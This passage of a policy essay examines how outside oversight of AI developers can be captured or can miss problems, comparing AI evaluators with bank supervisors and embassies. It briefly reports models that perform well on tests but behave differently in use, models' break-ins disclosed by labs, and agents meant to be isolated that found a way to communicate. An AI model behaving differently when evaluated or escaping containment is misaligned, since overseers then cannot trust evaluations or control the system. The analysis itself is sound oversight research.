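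SB 315 goes much further, although it names no public body to approve the auditors. If developers choose and pay their own, an auditor who cannot be refused access may still worry about being rehired. The law requires auditors to be financially independent, which may limit this problem, depending on how Illinois interprets the requirement. Kalkar and colleagues would have companies pay evaluators through a common fund rather than directly. They also criticise most of these laws for concentrating on catastrophic risk, which means an auditor could have excellent access and still never examine the harms that ordinary users meet.

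### The federal government's mixed position

No federal statute written for AI gives an agency the right to test a model before release. In the spring of 2026, the White House considered making such tests mandatory. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to approving new drugs, according to the newsletter AI Central. The executive order that followed in June provided only for voluntary early access through the National Security Agency.

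That same month the government showed it could coerce developers by other means. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts.

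Export controls are a poor substitute for a right of access. They let the government stop a model from reaching certain people, but do not entitle a tester to see how the developer trained it or what happened in its internal tests. They do give developers a strong reason to volunteer access, since the government could restrict any of them next. Developers then depend on the government's goodwill, and government testers might worry less about keeping theirs. But a developer cannot know in advance what will satisfy the government, and outsiders cannot tell whether safety was the reason for a decision. AI Central reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its safeguards for military use. Whoever controls an overseer with so much discretion over developers could use it for their own ends.

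The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, returned to voluntary commitments. Its promise of outside auditors sounds similar to the Illinois law, but no statute obliges the companies to keep that promise. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

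Some members of Congress want to go further with the FRONTIER AI Act, a July 2026 bill that would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, under which, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. With a threshold that high, an overseer with extensive access might still be able to do very little about what it found.

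### A supervisor with full powers

Bank supervisors have long had the access rights that AI overseers lack, and some have been captured anyway. Examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York work inside several of the largest American banks, which cannot withhold records from them or remove them for being difficult. If dependence on the host for access were the only cause of capture, these examiners should have been hard to capture.

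In 2009 the New York Fed's new president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, to examine why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and wrote the internal *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009). He found supervisors who deferred too much to banks and employees who were afraid to contradict their superiors. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up, even if some proved disruptive. The public learned of the report only because the official inquiry into the crisis later released it.

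Beim's evidence is stronger than the usual accusation of clientitis because it came from the supervisors themselves, at their employer's request. But people who have just lived through a disaster look for explanations, so the supervisors may have remembered more deference than there was.

While working at the New York Fed, Carmen Segarra secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations that show supervisors at work. Segarra, a lawyer, joined in October 2011 as one of the specialists the Fed was hiring to strengthen supervision after the financial crisis. It assigned her to Goldman Sachs and dismissed her seven months later. Jake Bernstein described the recordings in *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), which the investigative newsroom ProPublica published alongside a broadcast by the radio programme This American Life.

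In one episode, Goldman agreed to hold shares temporarily for the Spanish bank Santander, which helped Santander appear to meet European capital rules. The senior New York Fed official stationed at Goldman called the deal "legal but shady" and planned to challenge Goldman about it, but his team raised it only mildly at the meeting. Afterwards, one of Segarra's colleagues said they should avoid discouraging Goldman from disclosing such deals in future. The examiners could demand any document, but they still wanted Goldman to tell them which ones to ask for.

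In the other main episode, Segarra found that Goldman had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. The same senior official pressed her to soften this conclusion. She refused, and lost her job soon afterwards. Goldman said it had a comprehensive approach to conflicts.

The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra because of her performance. Dudley defended his staff before a Senate subcommittee in November 2014, saying a supervisor's job was more like a fire warden's than a police officer's. Segarra sued for wrongful dismissal and lost. The court held that the law protecting bank examiners who report violations did not cover the guidance she relied on, because that guidance was advisory. It did not decide whose account of the dismissal was right. The recordings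 cover one team at one bank, and listeners heard only the parts Segarra and the journalists selected. The recordings are good evidence that supervisors with full legal powers deferred to the bank, but they cannot show how common such deference was.

They also do not show that a voluntary system would have done better. From 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission supervised the largest investment banks under a programme they could join or leave at will. Two banks in the programme, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, collapsed in 2008. Christopher Cox, the commission's chairman, closed the programme that September and said that voluntary regulation did not work. Cox had a motive to blame the programme's design, because the commission's inspector general had just criticised how his staff ran it. Still, the two cases together suggest that legal powers are worth having but insufficient.

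### Which kinds of clientitis a legal right can cure

A legal right of access works best against self-censorship caused by fear of losing access. An official using Article 92 of the EU AI Act would have much less reason than METR's investigators at OpenAI to worry about being invited back, since a developer that refused access would face a fine. The official might still worry, as on Segarra's tapes, that an offended host would obey every demand but volunteer nothing. A right of access also doesn't remove officials' fear of their own superiors. It would not have protected Segarra from dismissal, because that power belonged to her employer rather than to Goldman.

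Selection is harder to fix, even with a legal right to demand records. That right lets the overseer choose the sample, which is much better than relying on whatever the developer volunteers. But the overseer can choose well only if it knows what records exist, and someone still has to find and explain them. Kalkar and colleagues describe a case in Michigan, where the state's auditor general asked the unemployment agency for data about its automated system. Nobody disputed the auditor general's right to ask, but the agency depended on an outside contractor to extract the data. It failed to supply anything complete and credible in time, and the audits suffered as a result.

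Several proposed rules would make withholding evidence less rewarding. Before testing began, an evaluator would list the evidence it needed. It would also record every request and refusal. An arbitrator with binding powers would settle disputes over access. The evaluator could also publish a finding of "insufficient evidence", so a developer could not obtain a clean report by withholding the damaging part. Private evaluators could adopt this last rule now, without a statute.

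Legal powers do almost nothing to stop an overseer from adopting the developer's outlook. An examiner with a statutory right to a desk inside a bank spends as much time among bankers as one who is there by invitation, and probably stays longer. AI auditors may start out even closer to the people they oversee, since many already belong to the same small community as developers' staff, and Kalkar and colleagues report that few other people are qualified for the work. When the Illinois audits start in 2028, many of the auditors will probably come from that community. The law can require auditors to be financially independent, but making them less like developers' staff would take other measures, such as cooling-off periods between jobs.

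## The case for sources that developers do not control

Overseers that work closely with a developer and overseers with a legal right of entry both rely on the developer's records and staff. Some critics think neither arrangement is enough, because an overseer that sees only the developer's evidence will miss whatever the developer missed. They want overseers to also have independent sources that the developer does not choose and cannot cut off, such as employees who speak up without permission, outside researchers, and people harmed by an AI product.

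### Evaluation on developers' terms

Kalkar and colleagues point out that developers hold the data, logs and models that evaluators need. Developers therefore largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what the public learns and how to interpret the results. Most of the new American laws and bills on outside verification also focus on these developers and their models. Kalkar and colleagues fear that the resulting system "can appear formally independent while conducting evaluation largely on developers' terms".

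Developers' own descriptions of outside evaluation partly support this. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes third-party assessments mainly as a way to confirm developers' evaluations or claims, though it adds that they can bring independent methods and extra expertise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company gives evaluators deep access and aims for them to understand its systems as well as it does. That would deal with much of the selection problem, but evaluators who understood the systems only as well as Anthropic does would still share its blind spots.

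The tests may have blind spots too. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) note that the companies that make and sell AI also play a major part in designing evaluations, which are used in marketing and in arguments about regulation. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that the same competitive pressures shape both the models and the tests. As developers and their models learn what evaluators look for, a model can do well on the test and behave quite differently in use. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, warns that AI capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check AI systems is not. Taylor, a former White House science official who now runs an AI company, wants public, standardised testing tools.

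Developers don't have all the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish information about how a developer built a model from information about what happens when people use it. The second kind is found in the organisations that use the model, and often nobody collects it. An employer might use one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants. Only the screening may need an independent evaluation, and an inspector at the developer's offices would not see how the screening affects applicants. *Reality Check* (2025) similarly argues that tests of a model's immediate output can show that an answer is inaccurate or biased, but not how the model changes a school or a workplace over several years.

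In-house teams also have too few people. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, the researcher Shayne Longpre estimated that AI systems now reach about a billion people, and doubted that developers' testers speak all of those people's languages fluently. He placed the UK AI Security Institute between in-house testers and fully independent ones. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), fully independent testers are more numerous, cover more subjects, have no conflict of interest and can respond quickly to a new problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) concluded that evaluations alone could not establish whether a model was safe, and that incident reporting and monitoring after release had to accompany them.

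An evaluator can be legally and financially separate from a developer and still not be an independent source in this sense, because many evaluators come from the same small community as developers' staff. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, that this overlap could create a "monoculture" in which people who think alike check each other's work.

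Kalkar and colleagues want more testing of AI in real-world use, and they have an interest in the outcome because two of them organise an initiative that does this work. But their point about missing information doesn't depend on their motives, since anyone can check whether an evaluation included evidence from users.

### How companies influence what overseers hear

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, looked at how a company's view of the evidence can spread well beyond its own offices. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly American, from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed them a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. These six came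 up most often:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies host workshops for policymakers on which harms matter most |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies meet officials privately or at dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund laboratories and research centres |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of their training data and publicise favourable uses |
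| Status | 7 | Officials want to be close to admired executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host media events |

These counts describe opinion in early 2024, before the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI. The sample was small and not random, and a channel that many experts mentioned may have had little effect. Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also stressed that some industry influence is useful, because companies have information that regulators need.

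Agenda-setting and information management are the forms of influence most relevant to an oversight body, because they affect what it looks at before it makes any judgment. A company can do both without lying. One interviewee said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they have far more data than anyone else. An overseer that limits itself to those details may do careful work on a question that the developer chose.

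But the findings on universities and the media count against relying on outsiders. A company doesn't have to change a researcher's mind if it can fund researchers who already agree with it. Another interviewee recalled asking a group of people at an academic conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share had. Outsiders may therefore be less separate from developers than they look, although a past affiliation doesn't show that anyone's work is biased.

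### What a second source adds

After Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders access to their operations, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure that the results would be useful. Access lets an evaluator look for problems, but a clean report is evidence of safety only if a real problem would probably have shown up in it, and that depends on what the evaluator had to work with.

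Suppose an oversight body examines 1,000 models, and 200 of them have a serious problem, so each model has a 20% chance of having one before the review. Using evidence that the developers selected, the body finds half of the real problems and raises no false alarms. It catches 100 bad models and passes the other 900, of which 100 still have a problem. A clean review therefore lowers the chance that a model has a problem from 20% to 100/900, or about 11%.

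The body could now read the same evidence again. If it missed the 100 problems because the developers' selections left them out, it will miss them again, and the chance will stay at 11%. Someone who mistakenly treated five clean reviews of this evidence as five separate tests would put the chance below 1%. In practice, a second reader might notice something the first overlooked, but rereading will not reveal documents the developers left out.

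Suppose the body adds an independent source that is worse than the review in both respects. It detects only 40% of real problems, and it falsely flags 10% of the models that have none. Suppose also that the two err independently, so the source is as likely to detect a problem the review missed as one the review caught. Among the 900 models that passed the review, the source flags 40 of the 100 bad ones and 80 of the 800 good ones. It does not flag the other 60 bad models and 720 good ones.

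- **If the source is silent**, the chance of a problem is 60/(60 + 720), or about 8%.
- **If the source raises an alarm**, the chance is 40/(40 + 80), or about 33%.

This source misses most problems, and two-thirds of its alarms about these models are false. It still gives the oversight body information that more reading could not have provided.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. The table below keeps the source's accuracy the same and changes only which problems it detects.

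| Which problems the source detects | Chance of a problem after silence | Chance of a problem after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Caught and missed ones equally (the example above) | 8% | 33% |
| Only ones the review also catches | 12% | 0% |
| Only ones the review misses | 3% | 50% |

In the middle row, the source is useless for models that have passed the review, because every alarm about them is false. An evaluator who trained with the developer's staff and uses the same tests may be close to this kind of source. The source in the bottom row is more like an employee who knows what the developer left out of the file. An overseer choosing where to put its effort should therefore consider both how accurate a source is overall and which problems it could reveal that the review could not.

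### Why outside alarms need inside access

A 33% chance of a serious problem is too high to ignore but too low to justify taking a model off the market. The overseer has to find out which alarms are real, and it usually needs the developer's records to do that. As Charnock and colleagues stress, most outsiders cannot see developers' live internal systems, so an outsider who suspects that a safeguard has failed often cannot prove it.

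An alarm also makes inside access more useful. A general request for safety records lets a developer decide what is relevant, but an overseer that has heard about a particular test can ask for its logs. The overseer also learns something if the developer says those logs do not exist.

Outsiders may have no chance of raising the alarm about some dangers. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in Science, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for disclosing the break-ins by their models, but writes that nobody outside the labs could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. If so, outsiders' detection rate for such incidents was close to zero, not 40%, and their silence was almost no evidence that nothing had happened. Only an evaluator with access or an employee willing to talk could have raised the alarm.

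Even a correct warning can get no visible response. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports on advanced models by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. It identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, it found no public record of a specific and proportionate response that the company attributed to the finding. This test is strict because a company may fix a flaw quietly or not credit the people who found it. An overseer with inside access could find out whether a flaw had been quietly fixed, which outsiders cannot tell.

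### When outsiders are wrong

Outsiders can be careless, which makes their alarms less informative. In the example, if the source raised a false alarm about 30% of good models instead of 10%, its 40 correct alarms would come with 240 false ones, and an alarm would raise the chance of a problem only from 11% to 14%. At a false alarm rate of 40%, alarms would be as common for good models as for bad ones, so they would provide no evidence of a problem.

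Outsiders can also be partisan. A competitor gains from a rival's embarrassment, and a campaigner may treat every flaw as proof that their cause is right. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies' complaints about regulatory capture, because they seem to serve those companies' interests. Kalkar and colleagues regard political and ideological conflicts of interest as harder to identify and contain than financial ones, which disclosure and recusal can manage. They would not let evaluators decide which risks deserve regulation, partly to ease fears that one school of thought will set the priorities.

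Kalkar and colleagues borrow a method from forensic science, which has had to deal with bias among well-meaning experts. They suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' routine work without telling them which cases are tests. An overseer could measure a professional evaluator's error rate this way, but not that of an employee who comes forward once. The overseer would have to judge that employee's report on its details and on whatever the developer's records confirm.

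An overseer can allow for bias in the reports it receives if it knows which way each source leans. Manipulation is more dangerous because the overseer may not notice it. If a developer quietly funds an apparently independent researcher, the overseer will take the researcher's silence as separate confirmation that all is well, and will be more confident than it would have been with the developer's evidence alone. Disclosure of funding helps, and Wei and colleagues recommend independent money for universities, think tanks and auditors. Disclosure rules would also need to cover other ties, such as depending on a developer for computing power or hoping to work there.

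Sorting the reports also takes staff. The Belfer Center counted 1,120 separate findings in its 449 reports, which cover March 2023 to August 2026. That is about 27 findings a month. It classed 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard. A small office could keep up with that, but complaints from the public would be far more numerous and mostly less precise. The EU AI Office, for one, has only a small evaluation unit, and false alarms would take its staff away from inspecting developers. For an office of that size, a few sources who can see what developers leave out would probably be more useful than a public inbox that nobody has time to read.

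## Did embassies that stayed close to their hosts report badly?

A few embassies that were close to their hosts failed so badly that their own governments investigated, and these failures offer a partial test of the case for independent sources. In one of the most thoroughly studied, the British and American embassies in Tehran in the 1970s had excellent access to the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, but very little contact with his opponents. Until very late in 1978, neither embassy expected a popular movement to overthrow him, and he fled in January 1979.

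### Why the embassies in Tehran avoided the opposition

The British and American governments both had a lot to lose by offending the Shah. Anthony Parsons, the British ambassador from 1974 to 1979, recalled in an oral history interview that 36% of Britain's military sales went to Iran. Posnett (2012), in *Treating His Imperial Majesty's Warts*, cites a 1977 government estimate that one contract, for more than 1,300 tanks, employed 6,000 people at a factory in Leeds and involved over 2,000 other firms. The Americans sold the Shah even more arms, and President Nixon had relied on him to keep the Persian Gulf stable.

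In 1979 the British foreign secretary, David Owen, ordered a rare internal inquiry into why his diplomats had misread Iran. Nicholas Browne, the diplomat who led it, worked through thousands of cables and wrote a 90-page report, which the Foreign Office kept secret until December 2010. *The fall of the Shah and a missed moment* (Blitz and Khalaf, 2010) reports Browne's finding that Anthony Parsons, the ambassador in Tehran, had far too little contact with opposition groups because he feared upsetting the Shah. The most important group he avoided was the followers of Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who took power after the revolution.

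Parsons gave a similar reason for not advising the Shah on how to govern. A review in the London Review of Books quotes his memoir, *The Pride and the Fall* (1984), on what would have happened if he had urged the Shah to be more democratic or to restrain SAVAK, the secret police. Such advice, he thought, would only "reduce our access to and influence with him". He also banned what he called "spying on Iran" in his embassy, with British contracts in mind, as Young (1984) explains in another review of the memoir, *Cyrus or Chaplin?*

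American diplomats were under similar pressure. In 1972 Nixon gave the Shah almost a free hand to buy American weapons. According to the London Review of Books, the United States then dismantled its own intelligence operations in Iran, while embassy staff came under quiet pressure not to meet the opposition. An official review in 1976 called meetings with the Shah's known opponents "politically difficult and sensitive" but still asked the embassy to have the widest possible range of contacts, without explaining how to reconcile the two.

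In Tehran, fear of losing access influenced whom diplomats chose to meet, well before they wrote their reports. They could write honestly about everything they knew and still mislead their governments, because they had not collected the information that would have made their reports less favourable. Editorial control over their reports, which today's AI evaluators try to secure, would not have helped them.

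### What the diplomats relied on, and what they missed

The embassies had few contacts in the opposition, so they depended heavily on the Shah and the Iranian elite. Parsons assumed that a ruler with so many informants must know more about his own country than an embassy did. When the Shah blamed student unrest on a few foreign-backed agitators, it never occurred to Parsons that the Shah believed it. Young guesses that the ban on spying left the British dependent on SAVAK, which tended to give the Shah only good news. Journalists made a similar complaint about the Americans, whose only link with the Islamic leaders was a junior diplomat who occasionally visited the holy city of Qom.

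The Soviet officials who showed Édouard Herriot around Ukraine knew there was a famine. The Shah, however, seems to have been misinformed himself, so he could have misled the embassies even if he was completely candid. A developer can be in the Shah's position, as OpenAI was when agents it had meant to isolate found a way to communicate.

The embassies missed a great deal. Parsons did not know that the Shah had terminal cancer, which made him less decisive as the protests grew. Browne thought the embassy overstated the Shah's popularity, knew too little about what Khomeini's followers were doing, and underestimated the appeal of Khomeini's simple message that the Shah must go. American analysts did not know what Khomeini was saying on the cassette tapes that circulated in Iran, or how many people heard them. In November 1977 the CIA reported that the Shah faced no serious domestic threat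 and had an excellent chance of ruling into the next decade.

A year later, with the country close to revolution, Parsons's reports were still encouraging. After meeting the Shah in early November 1978, he reported that the Shah had "recovered his morale", according to The Independent. The prime minister, James Callaghan, was more sceptical when he read the telegrams. He warned the Foreign Office not to be too influenced by the ambassador's optimism and added, "I wouldn't give much for the Shah's chance." This shows that someone in the capital could correct for an optimistic envoy, but by then the protests were so large that people needed little inside knowledge to doubt the Shah's chances.

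Parsons sensibly advised British companies against long-term investments in Iran in case something went wrong. By 1978 trade between the two countries was worth $1.5 billion a year, but British investment was only about $170 million. His advice suggests that the embassy was more cautious about the Shah's future when it advised businesses than when it reported to London.

### How much of the failure came from a lack of contacts?

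Browne put much of the blame on missing contacts, but he also blamed policy. He found that Britain's need to sell arms had discouraged frank talk with the Shah about his political problems until September 1978, when most of the damage was done. British diplomats had even shown the Shah a draft of a minister's answer to Parliament about torture in Iran, in case he objected. The Foreign Office has since used Browne's report to train diplomats for the Middle East. One former ambassador to Iran told Blitz and Khalaf that he used to check whether his staff's shoes were dirty, because clean shoes meant they had not been out meeting people.

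Parsons blamed his own analysis. In his memoir he maintained that the embassy had correctly identified the clergy, bazaar merchants and younger intellectuals as the main sources of opposition. He had failed to see that these groups, each with its own grievance, would combine. He had served in Turkey and several Arab countries, where the armed forces kept governments in power, and he expected the Iranian army to do the same. The London Review of Books' reviewer was not satisfied with this explanation. The embassy apparently had no Persian speaker who knew enough about the intellectual movements that were bringing religious and secular opponents together, so Parsons may have lacked the facts he needed for a better analysis.

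In January 1979 the staff of a House of Representatives intelligence subcommittee blamed the people who received the intelligence as well as those who produced it. The Carter administration was so fixed in its attitude to the Shah that it had little interest in news of the opposition, according to UPI's *House panel spreads blame for spook goof* (1979). One analyst told the subcommittee, "Until recently, you couldn't give away intelligence on Iran." Some warnings did reach Washington. The House Intelligence Committee's staff found that on 29 January 1978 an official daily summary had described the Shah's Islamic opponents as stronger than at any time since 1963. By May, a second daily publication was warning that there seemed to be little room for compromise. But in September both reported that the Shah seemed to have regained his confidence.

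President Carter saw it differently, and in November 1978 he complained to his senior advisers about the quality of the intelligence. *Policy Perception and Misperception* agrees with the House staff, arguing that the intelligence had become clearer by September but that policymakers were not open to it. The National Security Archive (2019), which collects declassified documents, likewise describes a "persistently rosy view" in Washington that the Shah could manage without help. Even an embassy with better sources would have had trouble changing that view.

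The most detailed study is Devlin and Jervis's *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis, Mid-1977* (1979). John Devlin had worked on the CIA's own reports about Iran, and Robert Jervis was a political scientist advising the agency. They found that American officials had very few contacts with the opposition until the autumn of 1978, mostly with its more modern, secular politicians. Better contacts would have helped analysts interpret the protests. When the streets were quiet, for example, analysts could have learned whether a demonstration had failed or nobody had called one. They might also have learned how well organised the movement was, and whether moderate clerics were free to make a deal that Khomeini opposed.

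But Devlin and Jervis thought the Americans' limited contact with ordinary Iranians mattered even more. Opposition leaders could only guess how many people would support them. When riots broke out in Tabriz in February 1978, the secular National Front was as surprised as everyone else. An AI oversight body could have the same problem if it relies on a developer's best-known critics, who may be easy to find and eager to talk but may know little about what the developer's employees think or how its products affect users.

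American posts within Iran also allow a small comparison. Consulates in the provinces were generally gloomier than the embassy, which told Washington in February 1978 that it did not share the alarm of its consul in Tabriz. Consular staff dealt with all sorts of people every day, whereas the embassy dealt mainly with the elite. Devlin and Jervis liked this explanation but couldn't rule out others. The consuls may have been pessimistic to begin with, lived in more rebellious cities, or felt less pressure to support American policy.

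### Evidence that required no special access

Devlin and Jervis gave more attention to mistakes that better contacts would not necessarily have prevented. The CIA's confidence in the Shah rested on two beliefs: that he would use force if the situation became serious, and that the opposition would split. Almost nothing short of a revolution could disprove either belief. Analysts took the Shah's restraint to mean that the situation was not yet serious, and an opposition that stayed united could still split later. The two beliefs were also hard to reconcile, because a violent crackdown would probably have united the opposition.

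Little of the important evidence was secret. The government repeatedly tried to organise rallies for the Shah and usually failed to win over the middle class. Merchants kept closing the bazaars, and the government could not or would not keep them open. Demonstrators returned to the streets after soldiers shot people like them, which showed how strongly they felt. Analysts could have drawn conclusions from this without meeting anyone in the opposition. But the CIA's daily publications concentrated on the latest events, and the agency produced no paper that focused on whether the regime could fall.

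Outsiders did little better. Some academics and journalists thought the Shah was weak, but Devlin and Jervis found no published article that expected him to fall by early 1979. Reporters had no arms contracts to protect and needed the Shah's goodwill less than an ambassador did, yet most of them also thought he would survive. This suggests that distance from the host would not have been enough. Nearly everyone found it incredible that unarmed crowds could remove a ruler with a loyal army.

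The inquiries also found different causes partly because they studied different things. Browne examined British policy and the embassy's reports, and found faults in both. Devlin and Jervis examined how the CIA used the information it had. They chose not to assess the quality of that information or how to improve it, so they were likely to find more errors in analysis than in collection. Their work still makes it hard to blame the failure mainly on closeness. More contacts would have improved the chance of an earlier warning, but analysts would also have needed to ask whether the Shah could fall, and policymakers would have needed to listen.

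Embassies can also be badly wrong when they have too little contact with the government, even if they know the opposition. The United States has had no embassy in Tehran since Iranians seized it in 1979, after the revolution, and European diplomats have had little access to the country's top leaders. In 2005 Britain and its partners expected a former president, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, to win the presidential election, but important parts of the regime backed Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who won. Blitz and Khalaf attribute part of the difficulty of predicting Iranian politics to this lack of direct contact with leaders.

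### Dacca in 1971

Iran had no second American embassy whose reports could be compared with the first's, but Pakistan in 1971 had something close to one. The country was then in two parts, on either side of India. On the night of 25 March, the army attacked Dacca, the capital of East Pakistan, to crush a Bengali movement for self-rule whose party, the Awami League, had won the national election. The United States had a consulate in Dacca and an embassy in Islamabad, more than a thousand miles away, and both followed the killings.

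Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, cabled Washington on 28 March that he and his colleagues were "mute and horrified witnesses to a reign of terror". He titled the cable "Selective genocide" and reported that soldiers were seeking out Awami League supporters and shooting them. Later cables described attacks on Hindus. On 6 April twenty Americans serving in Dacca used the Dissent Channel, a new procedure for objecting to policy, to condemn their government's silence. Blood endorsed their message, and the White House had him moved from his post within months.

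In Islamabad the embassy dealt every day with the military government that had ordered the attack. The ambassador, Joseph Farland, regarded the crackdown as Pakistan's internal affair and warned that indignation was not a sufficient basis for a diplomatic response, though he did not deny that people were dying. Later evidence supported Blood's account of a deliberate campaign against civilians. The death toll is still disputed. An official Pakistani commission put it at about 26,000, while the government of Bangladesh, formerly East Pakistan, puts it at three million.

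Policy at home could instead explain Farland's reporting. Nixon was using Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, as a secret channel to China and did not want to offend him. But Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told Farland about the channel only in May 1971, so it cannot explain what Farland wrote in March and April. Farland did know that the White House was friendly to Yahya, and that may have been enough to influence his reports.

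Blood's staff were close to people too, including Bengali friends who came to them for shelter, so it isn't quite right to describe Blood as the distant observer and Farland as the close one. The consulate had an advantage because its staff lived where the killings happened and could compare what the army said with what they saw. The embassy had to choose between Blood's cables and the assurances of the government responsible for the killings. The case suggests that an oversight body should worry more about what its observers can see than about whether they have sympathies.

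### El Mozote in 1982

In a dispute over a massacre in El Salvador, each observer depended on a different host. In December 1981 soldiers of the Atlacatl Battalion, an American-trained army unit, killed villagers in and around El Mozote, in an area where left-wing guerrillas were strong. Raymond Bonner of the New York Times and Alma Guillermoprieto of the Washington Post published accounts of the massacre on 27 January 1982. Three days later the American embassy sent two officers, Todd Greentree and Major John McKay, to investigate.

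| | Reporters | Embassy officers |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | Separate trips in January 1982 | 30 January 1982 |
| Who controlled the route | Guerrillas, who escorted them to the village | The Salvadoran army, which flew the officers over the area and escorted them on the ground |
| What they reached | The ruined village, where they saw human remains, and a survivor | A nearby town, where they questioned refugees with soldiers close by; the escort refused to go on to the village |
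| What they reported | Soldiers had killed hundreds of civilians; villagers gave Bonner a list of 733 names | Civilians had died, but the officers had found no evidence of a systematic massacre |

The guerrillas had taken the reporters to real evidence, although they had an obvious interest in publicising an army massacre and the Wall Street Journal's editorial page accused Bonner of being too credulous. In 1992 Argentine forensic anthropologists excavated a single building beside the village church and found the remains of at least 143 people, 131 of them children under 12. A United Nations truth commission concluded in 1993 that soldiers had deliberately killed the villagers, and found no evidence that the victims had died in combat. A panel appointed by the US secretary of state also accepted that year that a massacre had occurred and that official American statements about it had been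 wrong.

The embassy officers' failure to find evidence meant very little, because they had not reached the place where it was. The army's control of their route should have made readers in Washington cautious, just as the guerrillas' control of the reporters' route made critics cautious about the newspaper stories. An AI evaluator's report calls for the same caution. If METR had not disclosed that OpenAI chose which dates its Hugging Face investigation covered, readers might have taken silence about other dates to mean that nothing went wrong then.

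Selection explains only part of the embassy's report. Years later, Greentree told the journalist Mark Danner that his interviews with frightened refugees had convinced him there had probably been a massacre. But the embassy told Washington only that it could neither prove nor disprove that government troops had used excessive violence against the villagers. Officials then told Congress that there was no evidence of a systematic massacre, which implied that the embassy had completed an investigation when its visit had failed.

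The officers also knew what was at stake in Washington. On 28 January, two days before their trip, the Reagan administration had certified to Congress that the Salvadoran government was making progress on human rights, as American law required for military aid to continue. A finding that an American-trained battalion had just murdered hundreds of civilians would have immediately contradicted that certification. The Salvadoran army could keep the officers away from the village, but their own government had the strongest reason not to want a clearer answer.

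### Comparing human rights reports

Two statistical studies compare the State Department's annual human rights reports with Amnesty International's reports on the same countries, which gives broader evidence of how often closeness distorts reporting than a few notorious cases can. American embassies write the first drafts of the State Department's reports, and officials in Washington edit them. Amnesty is a campaigning organisation based in London that has no embassies to protect or arms to sell.

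In *How Are These Pictures Different?* (2001), Steven Poe, Sabine Carey and Tanya Vazquez compared State Department and Amnesty reports from 1976 to 1995 using the Political Terror Scale. Coders read each report and score the country from 1, where people live under a secure rule of law and torture is rare, to 5, where the whole population lives in fear of state violence. If a country scores 2 based on the State Department's report and 3 based on Amnesty's, the State Department has described less repression.

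The State Department and Amnesty often agreed. But at times the State Department was kinder than Amnesty to America's friends and trading partners, and harsher on left-wing governments. These differences shrank over the period.

The reports were harsher on opponents and softer on friends, as one would expect if the bias followed American foreign policy. Clientitis alone would not produce this pattern, because the United States also had diplomats in many of the left-wing countries. If living among their hosts had made these diplomats lenient, their reports on those countries should have been too kind as well.

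Nancy Qian and David Yanagizawa (2009) tested the influence of policy more directly in *The Strategic Determinants of U.S. Human Rights Reporting*. They measured the gap between the State Department's and Amnesty's assessments of each country, and compared how that gap changed when the Cold War ended for America's Cold War allies and for other countries. This comparison removes any lasting difference in how the two organisations judge a particular country, and any change that affected all countries equally.

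To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose that during the Cold War the State Department scored allies 0.5 points better than Amnesty did, and other countries 0.2 points better. After it ended, the gap was 0.1 points for both groups. The gap fell by 0.4 points for allies and 0.1 for the others, so the estimated effect of being a Cold War ally is the difference, 0.3 points.

Qian and Yanagizawa found that being a US ally during the Cold War significantly improved a country's treatment in State Department reports relative to Amnesty's. When the Cold War ended, Washington needed those allies less, but American embassies did not suddenly become more distant from their hosts. This suggests that policy at home was an important source of bias, although the statistics cannot show whether diplomats wrote gentler drafts or editors in Washington softened them. Amnesty is also an imperfect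 benchmark, because it may have been especially hard on American allies in the hope of influencing Washington.

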